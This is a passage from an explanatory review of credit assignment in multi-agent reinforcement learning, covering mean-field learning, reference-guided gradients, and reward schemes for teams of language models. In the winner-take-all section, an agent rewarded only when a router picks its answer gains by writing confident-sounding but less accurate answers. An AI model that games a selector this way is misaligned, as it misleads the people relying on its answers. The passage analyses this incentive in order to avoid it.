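The bound is a worst case, and influence may fade faster than discounting alone implies. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) notes that this can happen in systems where the effects of past states fade quickly. If the designer values all future rewards equally, the decay has to come entirely from the system. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) shows that the problem is intractable in the worst case, but that a large class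 of systems has the decay property.

Qu and colleagues tested their method on synthetic examples and a wireless network. In the wireless model, if two users send to the same access point at the same time, both transmissions fail. A user rewarded only for its own packets would have no reason to let a neighbour send, so κ has to be large enough to include the neighbours that user can block.

Even a moderate neighbourhood can contain many variables. In *Causality Meets Locality*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025) learn which state variables within κ links of an agent can influence its reward and ignore the rest. This shrinks the critic's input but doubles the error bound.

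### Replacing the crowd by its average

In mean-field learning, each agent's value function takes the agent's own action and the average action of all the others, instead of a separate input for every agent. With 1,000 agents and five possible actions, that average consists of five fractions, one for each action.

If an agent's reward depends only on these fractions, a larger team can even make it less noisy. When the other agents choose between two actions with equal probability, the fraction choosing a given action has a standard deviation of 0.17 in a team of ten and 0.016 in a team of 1,000. Yang and Liu accordingly list the gradient variance of mean-field learning as independent of N if the agents are interchangeable. They left mean-field learning out of their own comparison because their agents were not interchangeable.

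An average also leaves out which agent took which action. Suppose 1,000 agents split evenly between two sites, and agent i has to avoid the site that its partner chooses. The split is almost the same whichever site the partner chooses, so agent i cannot determine from the average which site to avoid.

Another danger is that each agent treats the average as fixed. Its own action shifts the average by only about 1/N, but that shift affects up to N agents. The 3.6-second delays in the road example are this kind of effect, and drivers who respond only to the average traffic will crowd onto the short road. A central controller that learns one policy for everyone from G avoids this mistake because it observes the result when all the agents change their behaviour together.

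*Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines averaging with truncation. It places the possible states on a network and estimates the value at each state from how the agents are distributed over nearby states. This estimate needs fewer inputs than one based on the full distribution or a list of individual agents, but averaging and truncation can each bias it.

### Guidance from an engineering model

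Yang and Liu's method does not need separate rewards. It takes the system state x, such as the load on each server, and a reference state x̃ that an engineering model recommends. It also uses an influence vector z_i, which describes how agent i's action changes x. The method measures the distance to the reference as

d = ½‖x − x̃‖²

and differentiates it with respect to agent i's action:

∂d/∂a_i = ⟨x − x̃, z_i⟩

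The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Agent i's gradient estimate then combines this derivative with the sampled team return R:

[(1 − α)R − α⟨x − x̃, z_i⟩] × score of agent i

The guidance weight α is between 0 and 1. After training, the agents no longer need the reference.

In the cloud-scheduling task, the reference divides the total load in proportion to the servers' capacities. Suppose two servers have capacities of 10 and 30 and loads of 6 and 12, and an agent has to place a job of size 2. The total load will be 20, so the reference is 5 and 15. Placing the job on the small server brings its load to 8 and gives a derivative of 2 × (8 − 5) = 6. Placing it on the large server gives 2 × (14 − 15) = −2. The method subtracts the derivative, so it favours the large server. Jobs sent to other servers affect this signal only through the total load.

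In Yang and Liu's congestion game, the variance of the guidance term levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents on, while the variance of the standard estimate kept growing. They claim that combining the two reduces the variance from order N to order 1. But this holds only for the mixing weight α that minimizes variance, which approaches 1 as N grows, leaving almost no weight on the reward.

With a fixed α, the variance still includes the standard estimate's variance multiplied by (1 − α)², and this term grows with N. Yang and Liu used α = 0.9 in their large tests. In the congestion game with 1,500 agents, this term alone would be about 57, which is a hundredth of the standard estimate's variance but nearly 30 times the guidance's variance. Moving α closer to 1 would lower the variance, but their bound on training time contains the factor 1/(1 − α)², which grows without limit as α approaches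 1. They have therefore not shown that training time is independent of N.

The theory rests on three main assumptions:

- Each entry of x changes by a limited amount per step, however many agents there are.
- The reference does not depend on the agents' policies.
- Moving towards the reference improves the expected return from every state that differs from it.

The last assumption matters most because it makes the guidance agree with G. Yang and Liu use it to prove that guidance does not change the stationary points, where the gradient is zero and learning can stop. But their proof also implies that, if the policies are flexible enough, the system matches the reference at every such point. The guarantee therefore covers only tasks where the reference is already the right target, although Yang and Liu say the reference need not even be reachable.

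For cloud scheduling, they prove that moving towards the reference reduces load imbalance, and assume that reducing the imbalance improves the reward. This is not always true, because the energy term in the reward divides each server's load by its efficiency. Suppose two servers of equal capacity have efficiencies of 0.70 and 1.08, and no jobs are waiting. Moving one unit of work from the more efficient server to the other raises that unit's contribution to the energy term from 0.93 to 1.43, but the guidance encourages the move whenever the more efficient server has more work.

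In tests with 50 servers, the bias appeared to be small. A guidance weight of 0.8 sped up early training, but a weight of 0.2 ended with a slightly better score (−8.75 compared with −9.04). The assumption is safer in the other large task, power dispatch, where generators adjust their output to meet changing demand. The reference in that task is the cheapest schedule that meets the demand, and the reward is highest when the system reaches it.

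The next table gives the test scores, and values closer to zero are better. Best-Fit is a central rule that puts each job on the fullest server with enough room. The greedy controller also acts centrally and chooses the generators' adjustments one at a time.

| Agents | Cloud, guided | Cloud, Best-Fit | Power, guided | Power, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −13.19 | −12.15 | −13.99 | −19.66 |
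| 200 | −10.51 | −10.58 | −14.72 | −17.70 |
| 1,500 | −10.41 | −10.66 | −13.83 | −18.15 |

Training was fast at every size. With 1,500 agents, the reward came within 10% of its final value after an average of 6.3 episodes in the cloud task and 7.7 in the power task. The cloud runs took about 35 minutes to reach that point on a laptop.

These results show that large teams can learn quickly with a good reference, but lower variance only partly explains their speed. As in the smaller cloud tests, the agents shared one network and the reference supplied knowledge about good solutions. In the largest cloud test, each agent also had only 75 groups of servers to choose from. Yang and Liu did not train any agents on the guidance alone, so it is unclear how much the 1,500 agents learned from the global reward.

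## Credit in teams of language models

Teams of language models can also learn from one global reward, but several remedies for dilution are harder to apply to them. An agent's action is a whole text, which may include pages of reasoning and many tool calls. COMA's critic outputs a value for each possible action, and aristocrat utility averages over all possible actions, but a language model could write too many different texts to list. Trying a different action means running a large model again, along with any teammates that respond to what it wrote. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, adds that an episode can last thousands of steps and that the other agents must wait for the slowest one.

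Many of these systems also grade only one output. For example, several agents may each answer a question, while a program called a router picks the answer that the user sees. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong show that it's impossible to tell from the grades alone which agents contributed. Suppose two agents are each right half the time, and the router always uses the same agent's answer. The other agent contributes nothing, but the grades have the same distribution whichever agent the router uses. A training method therefore also needs a record of what each agent wrote.

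### Comparing whole teams

The cheapest approach adapts GRPO, a common method for training single models. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and scores each one relative to the group, so it needs no critic. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, apply this to whole teams. A team consists of copies of one model with no assigned roles. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and decides when to send or read messages. Training on a problem has four steps:

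1. Eight teams of four agents attempt the problem independently.
2. A team earns 0 if it fails. If at least one member succeeds, it earns 1 minus a quarter of the fraction of its token allowance that it used. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model generates.)
3. The algorithm subtracts the mean of the eight rewards from each team's reward and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the team's advantage.
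4. Every token that any member generated gets its team's advantage, whether it belongs to a message, an action or private reasoning.

If three of the eight teams succeed and all eight use the same number of tokens, each successful team has an advantage of 1.29 and each of the others has −0.77. An agent that did nothing useful in a successful team gets 1.29 for every token, like its teammates. Comparing teams on the same problem removes the effect of the problem's difficulty, much as subtracting the mean reward does in the 0/1 example. It does not remove the cross-agent noise, and Jha and colleagues do not try to estimate each agent's contribution.

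Dividing by the standard deviation could also change what larger teams learn. Suppose each agent independently finds the answer 39% of the time, about the rate single agents reached by the end of training on one of the paper's tasks. With teams of four, at least one of the eight teams fails in 70% of groups. With teams of sixteen, all eight succeed in 99.7% of groups, so their rewards differ only because of token use. The division gives these small differences the same spread as large ones, so training would mostly teach the agents to write less.

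### Shared rewards and larger teams

Jha and colleagues compared this shared reward with an individual one on two tasks. In the first, each of four agents received a private number, and at least one agent had to submit all four in order. Teams with the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams whose members were rewarded only for their own correct lists. Under the individual reward, sending a number helps only the sender's teammates. Late in training, agents that never sent their numbers submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did. An agent therefore did better by staying silent, although its silence lowered the team's success rate by about six percentage points.

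The second task was to find the exit of a branching maze, which any agent could do alone. The shared reward gave 89.6% success and the individual reward 90.6%, a difference well within the noise. The individual reward also depended on the teammates, because the episode ended when one agent reached the exit and only that agent received a reward. The two tasks therefore show when a shared reward fixes a conflict of incentives, but they do not isolate the effect of dilution.

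Jha and colleagues trained the teams with four agents each, then tested them with up to sixteen without further training. The table gives the teams' lead in percentage points. In the maze, this is their lead over the same number of agents that had trained alone and could not communicate.

| Agents | Private numbers, lead over individual reward | Maze, lead over agents trained alone |
|---|---|---|
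| 4 | 80.7 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 84.9 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 17.7 | −1.6 |

With sixteen agents, every method struggled to collect the private numbers, while both kinds of team did equally well in the maze. The lead in the maze disappeared because enough independent searchers almost always find the exit. Collecting the numbers gets harder because an agent needs every transfer to succeed, and a larger team requires more transfers. If each transfer succeeds 90% of the time, an agent with three teammates receives all their numbers in 73% of attempts, but an agent with fifteen does so in only 21%.

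These tests measure how well a skill carries over to a larger team, and the agents don't learn at the larger sizes. When a skill carries over, a designer can avoid much of the dilution by training a small team and running a large one. Jha and colleagues say that an agent's training signal becomes noisier as N grows, but they didn't measure this.

Their set-up should also keep dilution mild, because the agents share parameters and, in the number task, all need the same habit. By the end of training, about 80% of the teams had converged on one broadcast per agent. MAGRPO, an earlier method that the paper describes, also gives cooperating models a common group-relative advantage but trains separate parameters for each agent, so dilution should affect it more. The evidence for *s³* comes from small models, with one training run per condition.

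### Paying only the agent whose answer is used

When a router picks one answer, a designer might reward only the agent that wrote it. Ben-Gal and Tong call this rule winner-take-all. In their example, the router uses agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The table gives values averaged over the router's choice.

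| Who is right | Shared reward | Winner-take-all pay for agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Return that agent 1 displaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 2 only | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Agent 1's contribution is the shared reward minus the reward the team would get if agent 1 were absent and the router had to use agent 2's answer. This is the wonderful life utility with absence as the fixed action. The displaced return is what agent 2 loses because agent 1 is present. In every row, agent 1's reward under winner-take-all equals its contribution plus the displaced return, so when both agents are right, agent 1 receives 0.8 even though its contribution is zero.

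Ben-Gal and Tong prove the corresponding result for gradients. The winner-take-all update follows the gradient of the agent's own expected reward. It differs from the gradient of the team's reward by exactly the agent's effect on its competitors' expected rewards, so an agent can gain by writing answers that the router is likely to select.

Suppose agent 2 is right 90% of the time. Agent 1 can write a plain answer, which is right 70% of the time and which the router uses half the time. It can also write a confident-sounding answer, which is right 60% of the time and which the router uses 90% of the time. Under winner-take-all, agent 1's average reward is 0.35 for the plain answer and 0.54 for the confident one. The rule is not factored, because switching to the confident answer raises agent 1's reward but lowers the team's expected reward from 0.80 to 0.63.

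The bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers. Winner-take-all did worse than the shared reward in all eight small simulated systems where the router responded to that content. Its agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 99% for agents with the shared reward. With real language models, Ben-Gal and Tong could not detect the bias statistically.

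### Three parts of the gradient noise

The shared reward has no such bias, and subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own output adds none. Ben-Gal and Tong consider two such baselines. One is the average reward over what the agent might have written, and subtracting it gives the aristocrat utility. The other is the reward when the agent is removed and the router chooses among the remaining answers. This second baseline only makes sense if the system still works without the agent, which may not be true of a chain in which each agent edits the previous agent's text.

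To compare such signals, they write each one as

signal = ḡ − β + ζ

where ḡ is the expected reward given everything the agents wrote, β is the baseline, and ζ is random error that averages zero. For the shared reward, β is zero and ζ is the luck of the router's choice. The variance of agent i's gradient estimate is then

floor + average of ω(β − B\*)² + average of ωζ²

Here ω is the squared length of agent i's score, and B\* is the best baseline that uses only the question and the other agents' outputs. The floor is the variance that remains with this baseline when there is no random error. The second term measures how far the chosen baseline is from the best one, and the third is the noise the signal adds.

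To see how the terms trade off in the two-agent example, suppose each agent is right half the time and agent 1 has one parameter, the log-odds of being right. Agent 1's score is then 1/2 or −1/2, so ω is always 1/4. The router's probabilities stay fixed at 0.8 and 0.2.

| Signal for agent 1 | Floor | Baseline mismatch | Added noise | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0 | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.085 |
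| Shared reward minus its mean | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.020 | 0.0225 |
| Exact removal contribution | 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |

The exact contribution is less noisy than the raw shared reward but noisier than the shared reward minus its mean. Removal subtracts all of agent 2's grade, while the best baseline would subtract only a fifth of it. With two agents there is little cross-agent noise to remove, so a poorly matched baseline can add more noise than it removes.

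A fair comparison with the shared reward should therefore subtract a mean first, as Ben-Gal and Tong do in their experiments. Each agent writes four answers to a question, the router makes one choice in each of four rounds, and the update subtracts the average signal of the other three rounds from each round's signal.

### Estimating what the team would earn without an agent

The exact removal contribution depends on the grades of answers that the router passed over. Ben-Gal and Tong estimate these grades with a model that predicts how likely each answer is to be right. For the answer that the router picks, they correct the prediction:

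estimated grade = prediction + (actual grade − prediction) / (probability of being picked)

The correction makes the estimate right on average even when the predictions are poor, but the correction can be huge. For example, the model might predict a grade of 0.6 for an answer that the router has a 1% chance of picking. If the router picks that answer and it is correct, the estimated grade is 40.6.

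The experiment measured the effect with three agents on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The agents were copies of a small Llama model with different prompts and separate trainable weights, and the router was also learning. The table gives the mean squared size of the gradient estimate as a ratio to its size under the shared reward. The true gradient contributes almost nothing to the mean squared size, so a ratio below 1 means less noise than with the shared reward.

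| Signal | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal contribution | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Removal estimate | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The exact contribution averages 0.37 over both stages, so removal is a good idea here, and the problem is in the estimate. As the router became more confident, it gave some answers a probability of only about 1%, and the effect of dividing by such small numbers outweighed the benefit of removal.

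The hybrid signal leaves out the division. It predicts an answer's grade from the share of the other answers that reached the same number, and uses only these predictions in the subtracted term. That term is no longer an accurate estimate of what the team would earn without the agent, but it doesn't depend on what the agent wrote, so its errors only add noise.

Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate the exact contribution because a program can check every maths answer. They used the extra grades only for measurement. In some systems, a designer with such a checker could simply reward each agent for its own answers, so estimates like these are more useful when grading is expensive.

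### Training with three agents and with nine

Less gradient noise did not detectably help three agents learn. Over seven runs of 500 updates, average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid and 3.4 with the removal estimate, but none of these differences was statistically clear. The removal estimate had much noisier gradients than the shared reward, yet it wasn't detectably worse. This suggests either that there were too few runs to detect the effect of noise or that noise was not the main obstacle in such a small team.

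Ben-Gal and Tong then tried teams of nine with a router that picked an answer at random. Dilution is especially severe with such a router because each agent's answer has only a 1/N chance of being used. The answer's effect on the expected reward therefore shrinks as 1/N, while the variance of a single right-or-wrong grade stays about the same. Suppose one way of answering is always right, another is always wrong, and the teammates are right half the time. An agent that sees only the grade needs 2(N² − 1) trials of each way before the expected gap between their average grades equals two standard errors. That is 16 trials of each in a team of three and 160 in a team of nine. When G is the sum of the agents' contributions, the agent needs only 4 and 16.

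Random selection also gives every answer the same probability, 1/9, which keeps the corrections in the removal estimate small. When predictions were based on agreement among the answers, the estimate's noise relative to the shared reward was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. These figures are for one of the two roles that were later trained, and the other role's figures were similar.

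Each team had three untrained agents and three copies of each of the two trained roles. Within a role, one copy learned from the shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the removal estimate. The copies started out identical and saw the same questions, the same picked answers and the same grades, so comparing them cancels differences between teams. The next table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the number of copies that collapsed, meaning they ended more than 5 points below the untrained model.

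| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal estimate | Collapsed copies, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0, 0 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0, 0 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4, 1 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6, 3 and 3 of 6 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 | 6, 6 and 5 of 6 |

Before training, Ben-Gal and Tong registered a test on the three lowest learning rates. The removal estimate beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. Its best learning rate was also twice that of the shared reward, which fits the theory because a noisy gradient makes large steps risky. With each signal at its best rate, the removal estimate gained 5.5 points more than the shared reward, although the uncertainty runs from 0.1 to 20 points.

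This is direct evidence that cross-agent noise can slow learning in language models, since the three signals had the same expected update. But the experiment favoured winner-take-all, because a random router removes that method's bias. The removal estimate beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, which was not statistically significant. The agents also never responded to one another, and all training used one set of maths problems.

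A router that favours good answers would be more realistic. In measurements without training, Ben-Gal and Tong tested one that favoured answers that several agents agreed on. With nine agents, the removal estimate still had only about a fifth of the shared reward's noise.

The advantage may not carry over to GRPO, which divides every signal by its standard deviation. This stretches a signal with small fluctuations to the same scale as a noisier one, as happens to token costs when all the teams in *s³* succeed. With three agents, the hybrid's mean squared update was 0.73 times the shared reward's without the division and 1.92 times with it.

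### Masking one worker at a time

Some systems can afford to replay part of an episode. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers search the web or run code. One model plays all the roles with different prompts. Each worker's reward is

0.9 × G + 0.9 × (G − G without the worker) + 0.1 × tool score

where G is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and the tool score measures whether the worker used its tools correctly. To find G without a worker, the method masks that worker's output in the recorded episode and has the model produce a new final answer.

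The middle term in SHARP is a difference reward, although the paper calls it a Shapley credit. SHARP computes it by removing one worker from the full team instead of averaging over coalitions. Two workers that find the same fact can therefore both get zero credit. After training, 13% of worker calls had positive credit, 4% had negative credit, and the remaining calls, about 83%, had none.

The first two terms sum to 1.8 times G minus 0.9 times the value of G without the worker, so the method subtracts only half of what a full difference reward would. If G were a sum of contributions, this would halve the noise from other workers relative to the signal. Masking a worker also keeps later workers' recorded steps, even those that depended on what the masked worker found. The reward may therefore not be factored, as can happen when a designer clamps too small an effect set.

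A different problem is that the planner's reward can favor fragile plans. In place of the middle term, the planner gets 0.9λ times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Suppose one plan succeeds 90% of the time but fails whenever a worker is missing, while another succeeds 95% of the time because its workers check each other. If λ is above about 0.06, the planner earns more from the fragile plan.

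In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6% over four sets of questions, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, the best method that gave every agent the same reward. On MuSiQue, one of the sets, accuracy was 47.0% without the credit term, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only and 50.8% with both. With 200 questions in that set, a single run's accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Computing all the credits nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds.

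The paper attributes SHARP's steadier training to a better signal-to-noise ratio, but these experiments measure accuracy, cost and how useful the workers were. They don't measure gradient noise or vary the number of agents, so they can't show whether SHARP reduces dilution.

### Credit for events and for starting new agents

A team's record contains many more decisions than agents. Zhang describes it as an orchestration trace, a graph of events such as messages, tool calls and decisions to start another agent. Zhang argues in the survey that if these events share one final reward equally, each event's signal becomes harder to distinguish as the trace gets longer.

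Zhang presents this "credit diffusion" as an informal observation, without a proof, a rate or an experiment. Zhang cites reports of unstable training when researchers apply GRPO to teams without normalizing each agent's rewards separately. As with an averaged reward, the difficulty comes from the random variation that the other events add, whether they belong to other agents or to the same one, and not from the division itself.

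Few methods try to give credit at this level of detail. Of the 84 works and systems in Zhang's collection, 23 assign rewards or credit to agents and only 2 to messages. One of those two estimates what would have happened without a given message. The collection is a selection, so these counts don't measure how common each approach is in the field.

Some systems reduce the number of learners instead. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has a central agent that can start up to 100 others. According to Jha and colleagues, training changes only the central agent. That agent has a large effect on the outcome, which makes its learning signal easier to detect.

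The central agent still has to learn whether starting another agent was worthwhile. Zhang points out that a record of what happened after the agent started a helper does not show what would have happened without one. Comparing all episodes with a helper to all those without could mislead, because the central agent may ask for help mainly on harder problems. A fair estimate needs examples of both choices in similar situations, or extra assumptions about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.
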